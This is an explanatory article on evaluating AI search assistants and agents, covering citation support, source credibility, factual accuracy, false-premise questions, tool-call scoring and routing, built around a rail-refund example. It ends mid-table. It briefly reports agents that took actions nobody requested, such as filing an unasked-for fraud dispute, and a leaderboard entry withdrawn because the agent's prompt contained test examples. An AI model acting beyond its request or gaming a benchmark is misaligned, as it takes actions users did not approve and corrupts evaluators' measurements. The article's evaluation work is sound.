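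The claims with no support were also less accurate. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when an adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when the support came from an uncited search result and 2.84 when the check found no support. So when a search result supported a claim but wasn't cited, the main problem was that the claim was harder for readers to check.

Invented links were rare, at about 1% to 2% of citations. Amani and colleagues classed a link as invented if the site reported that the page did not exist and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy. But nearly all the ChatGPT links classed this way had appeared in its search results. A search engine is unlikely to return a page that never existed, so many of these were probably real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them.

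The support grader agreed with human annotators on 93% of 30 examples. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 78% and 98%. The three annotators, who were authors of the paper, agreed with one another on 78% of their judgements, for a kappa of 0.17, which is little better than chance. The validation therefore provides little evidence of how well the grader handles difficult cases.

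*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) measures misplaced support with two grids, each with the answer's statements as rows and its listed sources as columns. One grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other marks which sources support each statement. Citation accuracy, the paper's name for precision, is the share of citations that also appear in the support grid. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting pairs, each a statement and a source that supports it, that the answer cites. If the rail assistant had listed the FAQ page among its sources, and that page also gave the half-fare rule and the 28-day limit, there would be seven supporting pairs. The answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness would be 57%.

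The team put 303 questions to public products through their websites and reported the results as of August 27, 2025. In four ordinary search products, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 68%, and thoroughness was only 20% to 24%. The sources they listed did not support 23% to 47% of the relevant statements. Some products also listed sources they never used. You.com's research mode, for example, listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds uncited, which made its answers look better researched than they were.

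Citation accuracy alone can hide serious gaps in support. In Perplexity's research mode, 58% of citations were accurate, but 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The broad pattern is safer to rely on than any single figure, because the grader's judgements had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 examples, and the results for GPT-5's research mode give the same value, 87.5%, for three different measures.

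Citations can get lost inside an assistant, particularly when it consists of several agents that pass notes to one another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026) traced such errors through three open-source research systems by comparing each agent's sentences with the material it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62%.

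The agent that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced about 85% of their errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were invented content, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations for supported content. The team told the agent not to use uncited information and, in a separate change, gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points. The results suggest that developers can fix many citation errors without a better model, but the study used only 20 questions, and its grader matched the human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

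### Why the two studies give different pictures

Onweller and colleagues seem to describe research agents that get about half their citations wrong, while most claims in the donated conversations appear to have support somewhere. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. In the rail example, checking each citation shows that 67% support their claims. A staged search for each claim finds 60% supported by adjacent citations, 20% by an uncited page and 20% by nothing. It is therefore accurate to say either that a third of the answer's citations fail or that four-fifths of its claims have support.

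The tasks differed too. People in the donated conversations mostly wanted ordinary answers, and the average number of search queries per prompt ranged from 1.8 on Claude to 4.6 on Grok. Those counts are closest to the top row of the tool-call table, where about 80% of claims passed. Onweller and colleagues asked for long reports that combined many sources, which gave the models more chances to confuse one source with another.

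The methods also err in opposite directions. Applying citations backwards, and possibly cutting pages short, would make support look rarer than it is. Searching every retrieved page can make it look more common, because each extra page is another chance for the grader to find false support. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of the pages it compares with an unsupported claim, and its mistakes are independent, it will find false support for about 45% of such claims after 30 pages. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 43 pages per prompt, so the share of claims with no real support may well be higher than Amani and colleagues report.

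For a company testing its own assistant, the staged search is more useful because it distinguishes lost citations from missing evidence. The company should still report the result for adjacent citations separately, since those are the links its customers will use.

### Whether the source was worth citing

A claim can match its source and still mislead if the source is poor. Vykopal and colleagues tested this with 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They entered the claims into the products' web interfaces in the second half of 2025, posing sometimes as a sceptical user and sometimes as one who believed the claim. They rated the cited websites, mainly with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, and checked whether the pages supported the answers.

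| Product | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Claims supported by any cited source | Claims supported by a credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

Non-credible sites made up a small share of citations, but long lists of sources gave users many chances to encounter one. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation source. On the war in Ukraine, the four systems together cited about 130 such sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

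The products may do worse on a new rumour than they did in this test. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim tested, and 89% of the ChatGPT conversations cited at least one fact-checking site. The credibility percentages also exclude unrated websites, which could matter most for local news.

A source's credibility also depends on the question. A programmers' forum may be an excellent source for a coding problem and a bad one for a drug dose. Seo and colleagues accounted for this in their test, which used 11,200 questions from 28 expert forums and produced 761,495 citations they could evaluate. Besides checking support, they rated whether each type of source suited the subject and whether its purpose suited the question. An advertisement, for instance, is a poor source when the user wants neutral facts.

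About 31% of citations failed to support the claim they were cited for, 27% came from unsuitable types of source, and only 5% had the wrong purpose. In medicine, law and finance, the share from unsuitable sources rose to 38%. Models that did well on one of the first two measures often did badly on the other. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% of citations failed to support the claim and 30% came from unsuitable sources, compared with 42% and 8% for GPT-5.

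Part of that contrast may come from how the team extracted claims. Anthropic's and Google's systems return the exact passage for each citation. For the other providers, the researchers took two sentences around each link, which could include a claim that the link was not meant to support. The headline figure for support failures is also lenient, because it counts only the bottom two levels of a five-level scale, for claims with tangential support or none. A reply that promised a refund but dropped the 28-day condition would have passed, and so would some claims that reversed the source's meaning.

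The results also suggest that more sources don't always make an assistant less accurate, so a long list of citations is not a reliable warning sign by itself. As the number of citations per answer rose from five or fewer to more than 20, support failures fell from 34% to 28%, while unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 32%. These figures compare different answers rather than the same model at different search depths, so they don't refute the tool-call experiment.

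It is also unclear whether more reasoning helps an assistant choose better sources. Vykopal and colleagues found that 86% of GPT-5's citations went to credible sites when it switched to its "thinking" mode, compared with 70% otherwise. But GPT-5 switched modes automatically, and may have done so for questions that had better sources. Seo and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary models from the same provider and found little difference in their choice of sources, although in one of the two pairs the reasoning model had fewer support failures (18%, compared with 34%).

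Small failure rates again add up over a whole answer. Depending on the model, between 71% and 96% of answers contained at least one citation that failed on support, suitability or purpose. An answer can reach the correct conclusion and still cite poor sources. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

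An answer can be one-sided even when every claim in it has a sound citation, so checking individual claims would not reveal the problem. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that, on debate questions, the four ordinary search products gave only one side of the argument between 49% and 90% of the time.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found no test that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability. The studies of credibility and suitability cover many of these steps, but they rate websites and types of source rather than individual pages. The rail company's outdated charter would score well on both because it comes from the company's own site.

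## Whether the answer is correct and complete

A claim can be false even though a source supports it, as with the outdated passenger charter, or true without a supporting source, as with the uncited claim about applying by post. One assistant could give the delayed passenger claims with all four combinations of true or false and supported or unsupported.

| | A cited source supports the claim | No cited source supports the claim |
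|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | "You are due £20," with a link to the current delay rules | "You can also claim by post," with no link |
| The claim is false | "Refunds arrive within 10 working days," with a link to last year's charter | "You are due a full refund of £40," with a link to the current delay rules |

Both claims in the left-hand column pass a check of the sources, and both in the top row pass a check of the facts. The false claim with a supporting source is particularly bad for careful users, because a passenger who clicks the link will find the same mistake there. To catch it, evaluators need a standard that does not depend on what the assistant retrieved, such as a reference answer that somebody keeps up to date.

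### True sentences that mislead

An answer can also be accurate and still leave out something the user needs. Factual precision is the share of stated facts that are true, and factual recall is the share of needed facts that the answer states:

factual precision = true facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

factual recall = needed facts in the answer / all needed facts

These resemble citation precision and recall, but they ignore the links and count only facts.

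Suppose the rail company's experts decide that the delayed passenger needs three facts: the refund is £20, the passenger can claim online, and the claim must arrive within 28 days. The assistant replies, "You are due £20, because a delay of 30 to 59 minutes earns half the fare. You can claim online or by post, and the money arrives within 20 working days." All five facts in the reply are true, so precision is 100%. The reply omits the deadline, so recall is 67%, and a passenger who relies on it and puts off the claim for a month will get nothing.

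Recall would also be 67% if the reply had left out only the online option, but that omission would hardly matter to someone with a claim button on the screen. Evaluators can account for such differences in importance by marking some facts as required and failing any answer that omits one.

Leaving out a condition sometimes makes a statement false. In a 2025 test by the consumer organisation Which?, Microsoft's Copilot answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. They aren't, so a grader should count this as a failure of precision as well as completeness.

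The facts an answer needs can also depend on who is asking. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes several models that gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they covered all four nations. In tests by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, the model Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard tax deadline. It should have asked what legal form the charity had, because the deadline depends on it.

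### Six chatbots and the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on facts too recent for any model to have learned in training. On each of 14 days in February 2026, a program collected the latest articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, about details such as a figure, a name or a place. Every question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were close to the correct one. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search on. Four of them later answered English questions that contained a false premise.

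| Chatbot | Accuracy on the 2,100 questions | Accuracy on questions with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Four of the six exceeded 90% accuracy on events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier. When the researchers switched off search for the English questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

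People rarely supply five possible answers with a question, so the researchers repeated the test without the options, using one day's questions from April. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers. Accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

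Lucky guesses explain only about three of the 16 or 17 points, since a chatbot that knew 83.6% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score 86.9%. The options probably help in other ways, such as by showing which detail the question is about or by suggesting search terms. One day's questions are enough to show that the drop is real, but not to estimate its size precisely.

Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They did not test human readers on the same questions, so nobody knows what score a careful person with a search engine would get. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also came first. They think writing the questions could have given it an advantage of about one point, which is more than its 0.6-point lead. They corrected four faulty entries in the answer key and left some ambiguous ones as they were.

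The BBC also restricts automated access to its pages, which may have put companies that respect the restrictions at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers sent the questions through the companies' APIs, although the paper describes the tests as covering the products that people use. Wang and colleagues found gaps between APIs and chat products, so users may have seen somewhat different results.

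A multiple-choice score also doesn't measure recall. The chatbot picks one fact from a list, so it cannot leave out a condition.

### The wrong source, especially in Hindi

Three models sorted the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause and classified 71.5% as retrieval failures. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. These shares are approximate, because all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors. The search engine isn't responsible for every retrieval failure, since the chatbot's model writes the search query and chooses among the results.

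All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. They wrote fluent Hindi, but their Hindi answers cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%.

Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on those topics in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the gap narrowed but did not close. They also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have made the searches favor English pages, so a user in India might get better results.

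The sailors example also shows a problem with the answer key. The test treated the BBC article as the truth, so a chatbot that relied on a respectable source with a different figure was marked wrong. Some of the 32.7% may therefore be disagreements between sources rather than clear errors. The rail company has an easier task, since it writes the rules its answers have to match.

### Questions with a false premise

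People often misremember what they are asking about. To imitate this, the researchers altered one fact in each of 100 English questions. One article reported that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure. The chatbots could choose 53%, four other numbers or "Insufficient information to answer".

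The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service, but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. With 100 questions each, chance can't explain a drop that large. GPT-5's true rate on the altered questions, for instance, is probably between 13% and 28%.

The scores are still a poor predictor of what a user would experience. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time. A chat has no options to choose from, and telling a user that the premise is wrong is a useful warning in itself. The share of false premises noticed is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary use. Even by that measure the results are bad, since Gemini 3 Pro missed one in five false premises and GPT-5 missed nearly two in three.

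The paper's scoring criteria are also inconsistent. In the main text, an answer that recovers the true fact earns a point, but a caption equates a correct answer with abstaining. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive because they cover four days, one language and mistakes the researchers planted.

A later test had more favourable results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Widespread rumours usually attract corrections that a chatbot can find, but nobody publishes a correction when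 one user mixes up two think tanks. An assistant could therefore be good at catching well-known falsehoods and bad at catching a user's own mistakes. The rail company should test its assistant on small mistakes, such as a passenger's question about the "60-day" deadline for claims.

### Journalists judge whole answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, asked journalists to judge complete answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), whereas multiple-choice tests mark a single detail. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences. Working in 14 languages, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing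 which assistant had written them.

The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a slant absent from its source. They rated each criterion as no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader" and minor otherwise. The context criterion is close to factual recall because it covers whether a non-expert would get a complete picture.

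The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Some answers had more than one of these problems. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, which raised the overall figure considerably. The other three assistants together had a significant issue of some kind in about 34% of their answers. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

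Many of the factual errors came from old information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but weeks later ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope in some answers. One Copilot answer did so while also giving the date of his death. The assistants had the most trouble with questions about fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

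The 45% and Suzgun and colleagues' scores measure different things, so together they don't show that chatbots went from 55% to 90% accuracy in nine months. An answer with every fact right could count towards the 45% because of a bad link. The 20% for accuracy isn't comparable with those scores either, because it covers every fact in a complete answer. An assistant that gets 98% of individual facts right would score 98% on a test that asked for one fact at a time, but if its errors are independent, about 18% of its ten-fact answers would contain at least one error.

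The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one of the four, but could not stop them from judging all four too harshly. Project teams did review every significant issue the journalists recorded and check that the evidence was clear, which should have removed some weak complaints. The questions also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users ask for that, and it may have changed how often the assistants made sourcing errors.

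The BBC's own results suggest that the assistants were improving. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, even though the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second. The two rounds used somewhat different questions and definitions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Newer versions have since replaced the assistants in the study. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the report came out in October 2025. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gives the October 2025 figures. Those figures are best read as a record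 of free assistants in mid-2025.

### Counting facts about public services

Reviews by hundreds of journalists are too slow to repeat for every new model. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) automated the job for questions about British public services with CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark from the Open Data Institute. They used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to generate 22,066 questions with reference answers from 2,781 pages of the government's website, GOV.UK. The team used posts from online forums to make the questions sound natural, but they still average 120 characters, or about 20 words, compared with about seven words for the Warsaw students' questions.

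The researchers tested 11 models without web search, most of them on 7,355 of the questions and OpenAI's four commercial models on 500. A classifier first set aside answers that declined the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, then split each remaining answer into single claims and compared them with the facts in the reference answer. The score combines precision and recall:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

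recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of facts in the reference answer. The researchers measured length as the number of claims in the answer minus K.

In the rail example, the reference answer has three facts, and the reply that omits the deadline makes five true claims. Two of them, the £20 and the online claim, appear in the reference answer. Precision is 40% and recall is 67%, so the formula gives a score of 0.50. The claims about postal applications and working days lower the score even though they are true, because the reference answer does not mention them.

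Recall has the opposite flaw, because the formula counts supported claims without checking whether they state different facts. A reply that stated the £20 refund three times in different words would have three supported claims and score a perfect 1.0 without mentioning the deadline. As written, the formula does not penalise repetition, although the researchers intended it to.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most models had a much higher median than average because most answers matched the reference closely while a minority failed badly. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81. No model declined more than 1.4% of the questions. The models also added many claims that were not in the reference answers, from about 5 per answer for Gemini 3 Flash to almost 17 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

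The scores are hard to reconcile with the lengths of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 could average 0.87 only if the grader judged at least 77% of its claims, on average, to be supported. If a reference answer had ten facts, a typical answer from that model would have about 27 claims, and the grader would have had to find support for roughly 20 of them in those ten facts. Either many of the claims were repetitions or the grader marked unsupported claims as supported. Majithia and colleagues report that the grader's judgements closely matched those of human checkers on a sample of 100 outputs, but they give no agreement rate.

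The reference answers have faults too. Three people reviewed only 100 of them, and one of the paper's printed examples contradicts itself, giving three weeks as the usual time for a tax refund but adding that it "can take up to 10 days". A score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean 87% accuracy. The scores also can't predict how well a complete product such as GOV.UK Chat would do, because the models had no access to GOV.UK. The individual errors are more informative. For example, Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly gave a court order as a requirement for adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. The Open Data Institute points out that a parent who followed this advice would face needless stress and expense.

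### What happened when answers got shorter

The experiment on concise answers was weaker than the Open Data Institute's announcement suggests. The announcement states that accuracy fell when researchers forced the models to be more concise, which would be awkward for public services because they generally want short answers.

The researchers ran the test again with three sample questions and answers added to the prompt, but without a shorter limit. Six of the 11 models then made fewer claims. Five of those six scored lower, by between 0.006 and 0.045, and the sixth, GPT-5.2, scored slightly higher. Four of the five models that wrote longer answers scored higher. The paper's text describes GPT-5.2's answers as longer and less accurate, but its tables show that this was true of o3.

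Most of the shorter answers were only slightly shorter. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 16.6 extra claims to 15.9. Only Llama 3.1 8B shortened its answers substantially, from 8.4 extra claims to 5.0, and its score also fell the most.

A score can also fall without the answers containing more false statements, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to match the reference, which can lower its recall. The paper does not report precision and recall separately, so it is unclear whether the models made more mistakes or left more out. The sample answers may have changed what the models wrote about as well as how much they wrote.

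If shorter answers contain more errors, the developers need to improve retrieval or the model, but if shorter answers omit conditions, an instruction to always include deadlines and exceptions might be enough. The rail company could find out which is happening by having people count false statements and missing deadlines separately, in answers written with and without a real word limit.

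## Whether the assistant picks the right tool and route

In the BBC news test, chatbots failed to find the right page far more often than they misread it. The steps an assistant takes before replying can therefore matter more than how it writes the reply. For the delayed passenger, the rail assistant has to look up when the train arrived, find the current delay rules and submit one claim once the passenger agrees. Evaluators score these steps separately from the reply because a reply can be right by luck. For example, a model could guess that the refund is £20 without looking up the train.

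### Five decisions behind a tool call

Using a tool involves at least five decisions. One concerns the arguments, meaning the details in a tool call, such as a train number and a date.

| Decision | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The assistant accepts the passenger's "47 minutes" without checking the train's record |
| Which tool to call | It opens the live departure board, which does not show yesterday's trains |
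| What arguments to send | It looks up the right train on the wrong date |
| How to read the result | It takes an arrival time of 10:47 to mean a delay of 47 minutes |
| When to stop | It submits the claim, gets a slow response and submits it again |

These mistakes need different fixes. A clearer description of the date format might fix the arguments, while the claims system itself should reject a duplicate claim. Later decisions also depend on earlier ones, since an assistant that looked up the wrong date cannot read the right arrival time. To score the reading separately, evaluators can give the model the correct record and check what it writes.

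Assistants can stop too early or too late. *𝜏-knowledge*, an analysis by Sierra, which sells customer-service assistants, describes both mistakes in a simulated bank. Weaker models searched the bank's documents once, at the start, and did not search again when the customer raised something new. Many models did what the customer needed and then did something nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who needed a replacement card. Searching more often did not guarantee better results, since GPT-5.5 completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches per task (9.1 compared with 19.4).

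### Deciding when to search

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 requests to an assistant need a web search. The assistant searches for 400 requests, of which 260 needed it.

| | Searched | Did not search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a search | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Did not need a search | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| All requests | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Search recall is the share of requests needing a search that got one, here 260/300, or 87%. Search precision is the share of searches that were needed, here 260/400, or 65%. The assistant made the right decision for 82% of requests, but that figure is a poor summary because an assistant that never searched would score 70%. The two kinds of mistake also have different effects. The 40 missed searches may produce outdated answers, while the 140 unnecessary ones waste time and money and occasionally bring in a misleading page.

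Evaluators can determine which requests need a search by having people label them in advance, or by running each request with and without search and seeing whether the answer improves. Amani and colleagues took the second approach with 1,000 prompts from donated ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT had searched the web for half of them. The researchers sent all 1,000 to four models through their APIs and let each model decide whether to search. They then switched search off and reran each model on the prompts for which it had searched. A model grader scored the answers from 1 to 5.

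| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality, with search | Factuality, same prompts without search | Factuality, prompts it chose not to search | Average factuality, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 | 3.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 | 3.48 |

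The last column is a weighted average of the scores for searched and unsearched prompts. GPT-5.3-chat came within 0.05 points of Grok 4.3 overall with less than a fifth as many searches. When it searched, its answers also became more complete (from 2.56 to 3.52) and more relevant (from 3.26 to 4.06). Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat but gained little. Its completeness rose from 3.30 to 3.47, but its relevance fell from 3.85 to 3.72, and its factuality also fell.

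The experiment can't show that GPT-5.3-chat made the best decisions about when to search, because nobody tested the 860 prompts it didn't search with search switched on. Amani and colleagues infer from the high scores on unsearched prompts that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search, but those prompts may have been easier, and searching might have improved the answers further. If the 500 prompts that ChatGPT originally searched were the ones that needed it, GPT-5.3-chat's recall could be no higher than 28%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's precision no higher than 61%, though ChatGPT's original decisions may also have been wrong.

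The small differences are also uncertain. In a check of 30 answers, the grader's factuality score was within one point of the human annotators' median only 67% of the time. A systematic bias in the grader, such as giving lower scores to answers full of search results, could explain Claude's drop of 0.12 points, even though the drop is statistically significant. Such a bias is less likely to explain GPT-5.3-chat's gain of 0.69 points.

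Some of the variation comes from developers' instructions to the model. Amani and colleagues took the search instructions for three OpenAI models from system prompts that outsiders had extracted and published, then swapped them. o4-mini searched for 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat's searches rose only from 140 to 169 with o4-mini's instructions. A developer can reduce unnecessary searches by rewriting the instructions, but the model matters more. Given the same instructions, o4-mini searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat.

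Two assistants that both decide to search may also get very different pages. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube were among the sites that ChatGPT's and Grok's search engines returned most often, but Claude's never returned either site. An evaluator who counts only the decision to search would miss this difference.

### Three ways to score a tool call

The easiest way to check a tool call is to compare it with a reference answer. Patil, Mao and colleagues built a widely used test of this kind, described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). A program splits the model's call into its function name and arguments and checks both against the permitted answers. It doesn't run the call, which makes it practical to test thousands of functions. The benchmark also includes requests for which the model should call nothing, and longer tasks in which each call changes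 the situation for the next. Leading models did well on single calls in 2025 but had more trouble with memory and long tasks.

Matching can reject a good call. The rail assistant could find the train by its number or by its route and departure time, but if the reference lists only one of these, a call that uses the other would fail. Matching also doesn't check what the assistant does after the call. The assistant might request the arrival time correctly and then ignore the result.

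The second method is to let the assistant finish the task and then check the database. In Sierra's τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, the assistant talks to it and calls tools, and a program checks whether the right records have changed. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* introduced the current version in March 2026, with voice conversations and a simulated bank called τ-Banking. The assistant has to find the relevant policies in the bank's 698 documents and carry them out in the right order. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the policies for the two requests interact.

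Scores on the banking tasks have risen quickly but are still low. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt. Even when the researchers gave models the right documents, the best result was about 40%, so finding the documents was only part of the problem. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing company, now lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. The two companies' tests may use different search tools, so better models may not explain all of the rise from 37.4% to 51.3%. Some of the older τ-bench tasks have become too easy to separate the leading models; for example, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on telephone and internet support.

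A database check catches the unrequested fraud dispute because it creates an extra record, but it misses errors that leave no record. The rail assistant could file the claim correctly but wrongly tell the passenger that the money will arrive tomorrow, or it could file the claim without asking permission. If the passenger isn't entitled to anything, the database should stay unchanged, so an assistant that did nothing would also pass the check.

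The expected outcome can be wrong too. Sierra corrected many of the original airline, retail and telecom tasks after outside audits, including one by Amazon, found ambiguities and incorrect expected actions. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a university leaderboard, uses only a cleaned subset of the airline tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, the leaderboard withdrew one agent's results on the original airline tasks in December 2025 because the agent's prompt contained examples from the test.

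Evaluators also have to decide how to score partly finished tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office tasks in simulated business software. It gives credit for each objective an assistant completes but scores the whole task as zero if the assistant breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% by this measure, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks. The lower figure is the better guide for a passenger who wants a refund, because a partly completed claim doesn't get them one.

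The third method is to review the whole sequence of steps. A person or a model grader reads the messages, calls and results and checks them against written rules, such as "the assistant got consent before submitting the claim". This catches skipped identity checks and lucky guesses, but it is slow, and reviewers may mark down an unusual route that works. The steps can also look correct when the claims system has failed to save the claim. The rail company could check the database after every test, use a program to check for the few steps that must always happen, and have people read a sample of the conversations.

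### Small errors over many steps

If failures are independent and each step succeeds 98% of the time, the rail assistant gets through all six steps in about 89% of cases. At 97% per step, that falls to 83% (0.97⁶). To complete 95% of tasks, the assistant would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time at each step. The problem gets worse in longer tasks, such as those in τ-Banking, which need 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33. At 97% per call, an assistant would get through ten calls 74% of the time and 33 calls only 37% of the time.

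Real failures are rarely independent. When Sierra tested voice assistants, the most common problem was identifying the customer. An assistant that misheard a name or an email address could not open the account, so every later step failed too. When failures cluster like this, fewer conversations fail than you would calculate by assuming independence. If every failure in the six-step example fell in the same 3% of conversations, the other 97% would succeed.

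Assistants can also recover from errors. If the assistant noticed and repaired half of its failed steps, each step would succeed 98.5% of the time and all six would succeed 91% of the time. Multiplying the success rates therefore helps explain why a long task is difficult, but evaluators still have to run complete tasks to find out how often the assistant finishes them. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best voice assistant finished 30% of complete tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, while the best text models finished about 85%.

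### Routing by intent and between models

Before any of these steps, the router has to identify what the user wants (the intent) and send the request to the right place. The rail company's router might have labels for timetable questions, refund claims, complaints, emergencies and requests for a human. GOV.UK Chat also routes questions before answering them. Overall accuracy is misleading because some labels are rare. If ten of 1,000 messages are emergencies, a router that never recognises one can still be 99% accurate. Evaluators should report precision and recall for each label and include messages that need two labels, like the delayed passenger's.

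Routing between models is mainly a way to save money or time by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. Evaluators need to compare it with the simplest alternatives, using only the cheap model or only the strong one. In an invented example, the rail company tests a cheap model that costs 1p per answer and a strong one that costs 10p on the same 1,000 questions. Both models get the same 780 right, only the strong one gets another 140 right, only the cheap one gets another 20 right, and both get the remaining 60 wrong.

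| Method | Correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap model | 800 | £10.00 |
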